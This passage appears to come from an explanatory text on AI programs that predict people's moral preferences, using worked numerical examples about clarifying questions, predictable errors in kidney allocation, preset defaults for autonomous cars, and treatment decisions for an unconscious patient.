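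Each check adds a question, and people give worse answers as they tire. If fatigue doubles r from 0.05 to 0.10 and lowers s from 0.9 to 0.8, the threshold for asking falls from 0.85 to 0.70. The number of questions doesn't measure the whole burden, though. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, participants whose assistant was trained to ask questions answered fewer of them and got better results, but wrote longer replies.

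Refitting also makes the program less predictable. A patient's chances could depend on whether the committee met before or after an update, so the hospital should record each change and say when it takes effect.

### Errors that users can anticipate

A program with slightly more errors can be safer if people know where to look for them. Suppose one program makes 80 errors in 1,000 votes, all among the 200 votes it marks as close, and another makes 60 errors, scattered at random. The committee has time to review 200 votes from either program and catches 90% of the errors it sees. Reviewing the first program's close votes leaves 8 errors. A random sample of 200 votes from the second program contains about 12 errors, so about 49 of its 60 errors remain after review.

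These numbers are invented, but the parenting chatbot experiment gives the idea some support, since parents tolerated reasonable errors better than baffling ones. A simple model with a few readable weights makes patterns easier to see, and presenting the program as less human-like may stop users from assuming it fails where a person would.

A simpler model with more predictable errors is usually somewhat less accurate. For kidney choices the loss may be small, since weighted sums predicted people's answers almost as well as more complex models did. Developers should still check that the predictable errors don't all fall on the same people, because an error that everyone can anticipate may deny kidneys to one group of patients every time.

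### When there is no time to ask

A car whose brakes have failed can't ask its passenger what to do, but that doesn't make its prediction more reliable. The people responsible have to agree on the rules beforehand, including what the car does when its model's prediction is uncertain.

Designers can forbid some considerations altogether, as the German ethics commission proposed for personal features such as age. They can also choose a default that doesn't require a prediction, such as braking in the lane, and let the model depart from it only in kinds of cases that people have reviewed in advance. This loses some good choices in situations nobody foresaw, but it limits how much a wrong weight in the model can affect what the car does.

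Medical emergencies sometimes allow a default that buys time. Suppose Maria is unconscious and nobody can reach her husband. Doctors can start a ventilator and stop it later if he explains that she would have refused it, but they can't reverse a death. Let q now be the chance that she would want treatment. If wrongly withholding it is ten times as bad as wrongly starting it, starting is better when

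$$1 - q < 10q$$

which means whenever q is above 1/11, or about 9%. A program would have to be more than 91% sure that she would refuse before it recommended doing nothing. The factor of ten is invented, and someone who dreads unwanted treatment would choose a smaller one. That is a moral judgement which Maria can make in advance, and which a developer shouldn't make for her.

Chen and Xie found less support for programming a robot to divert the train than for the robot diverting it. People should therefore approve the rule itself, not just its result in one case.

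The rules still won't cover every emergency. They might not cover the rescue by Baum's household robot, for example. A system that acts then should record what it did and the facts it acted on, so that people can decide whether they want it to do the same next time.
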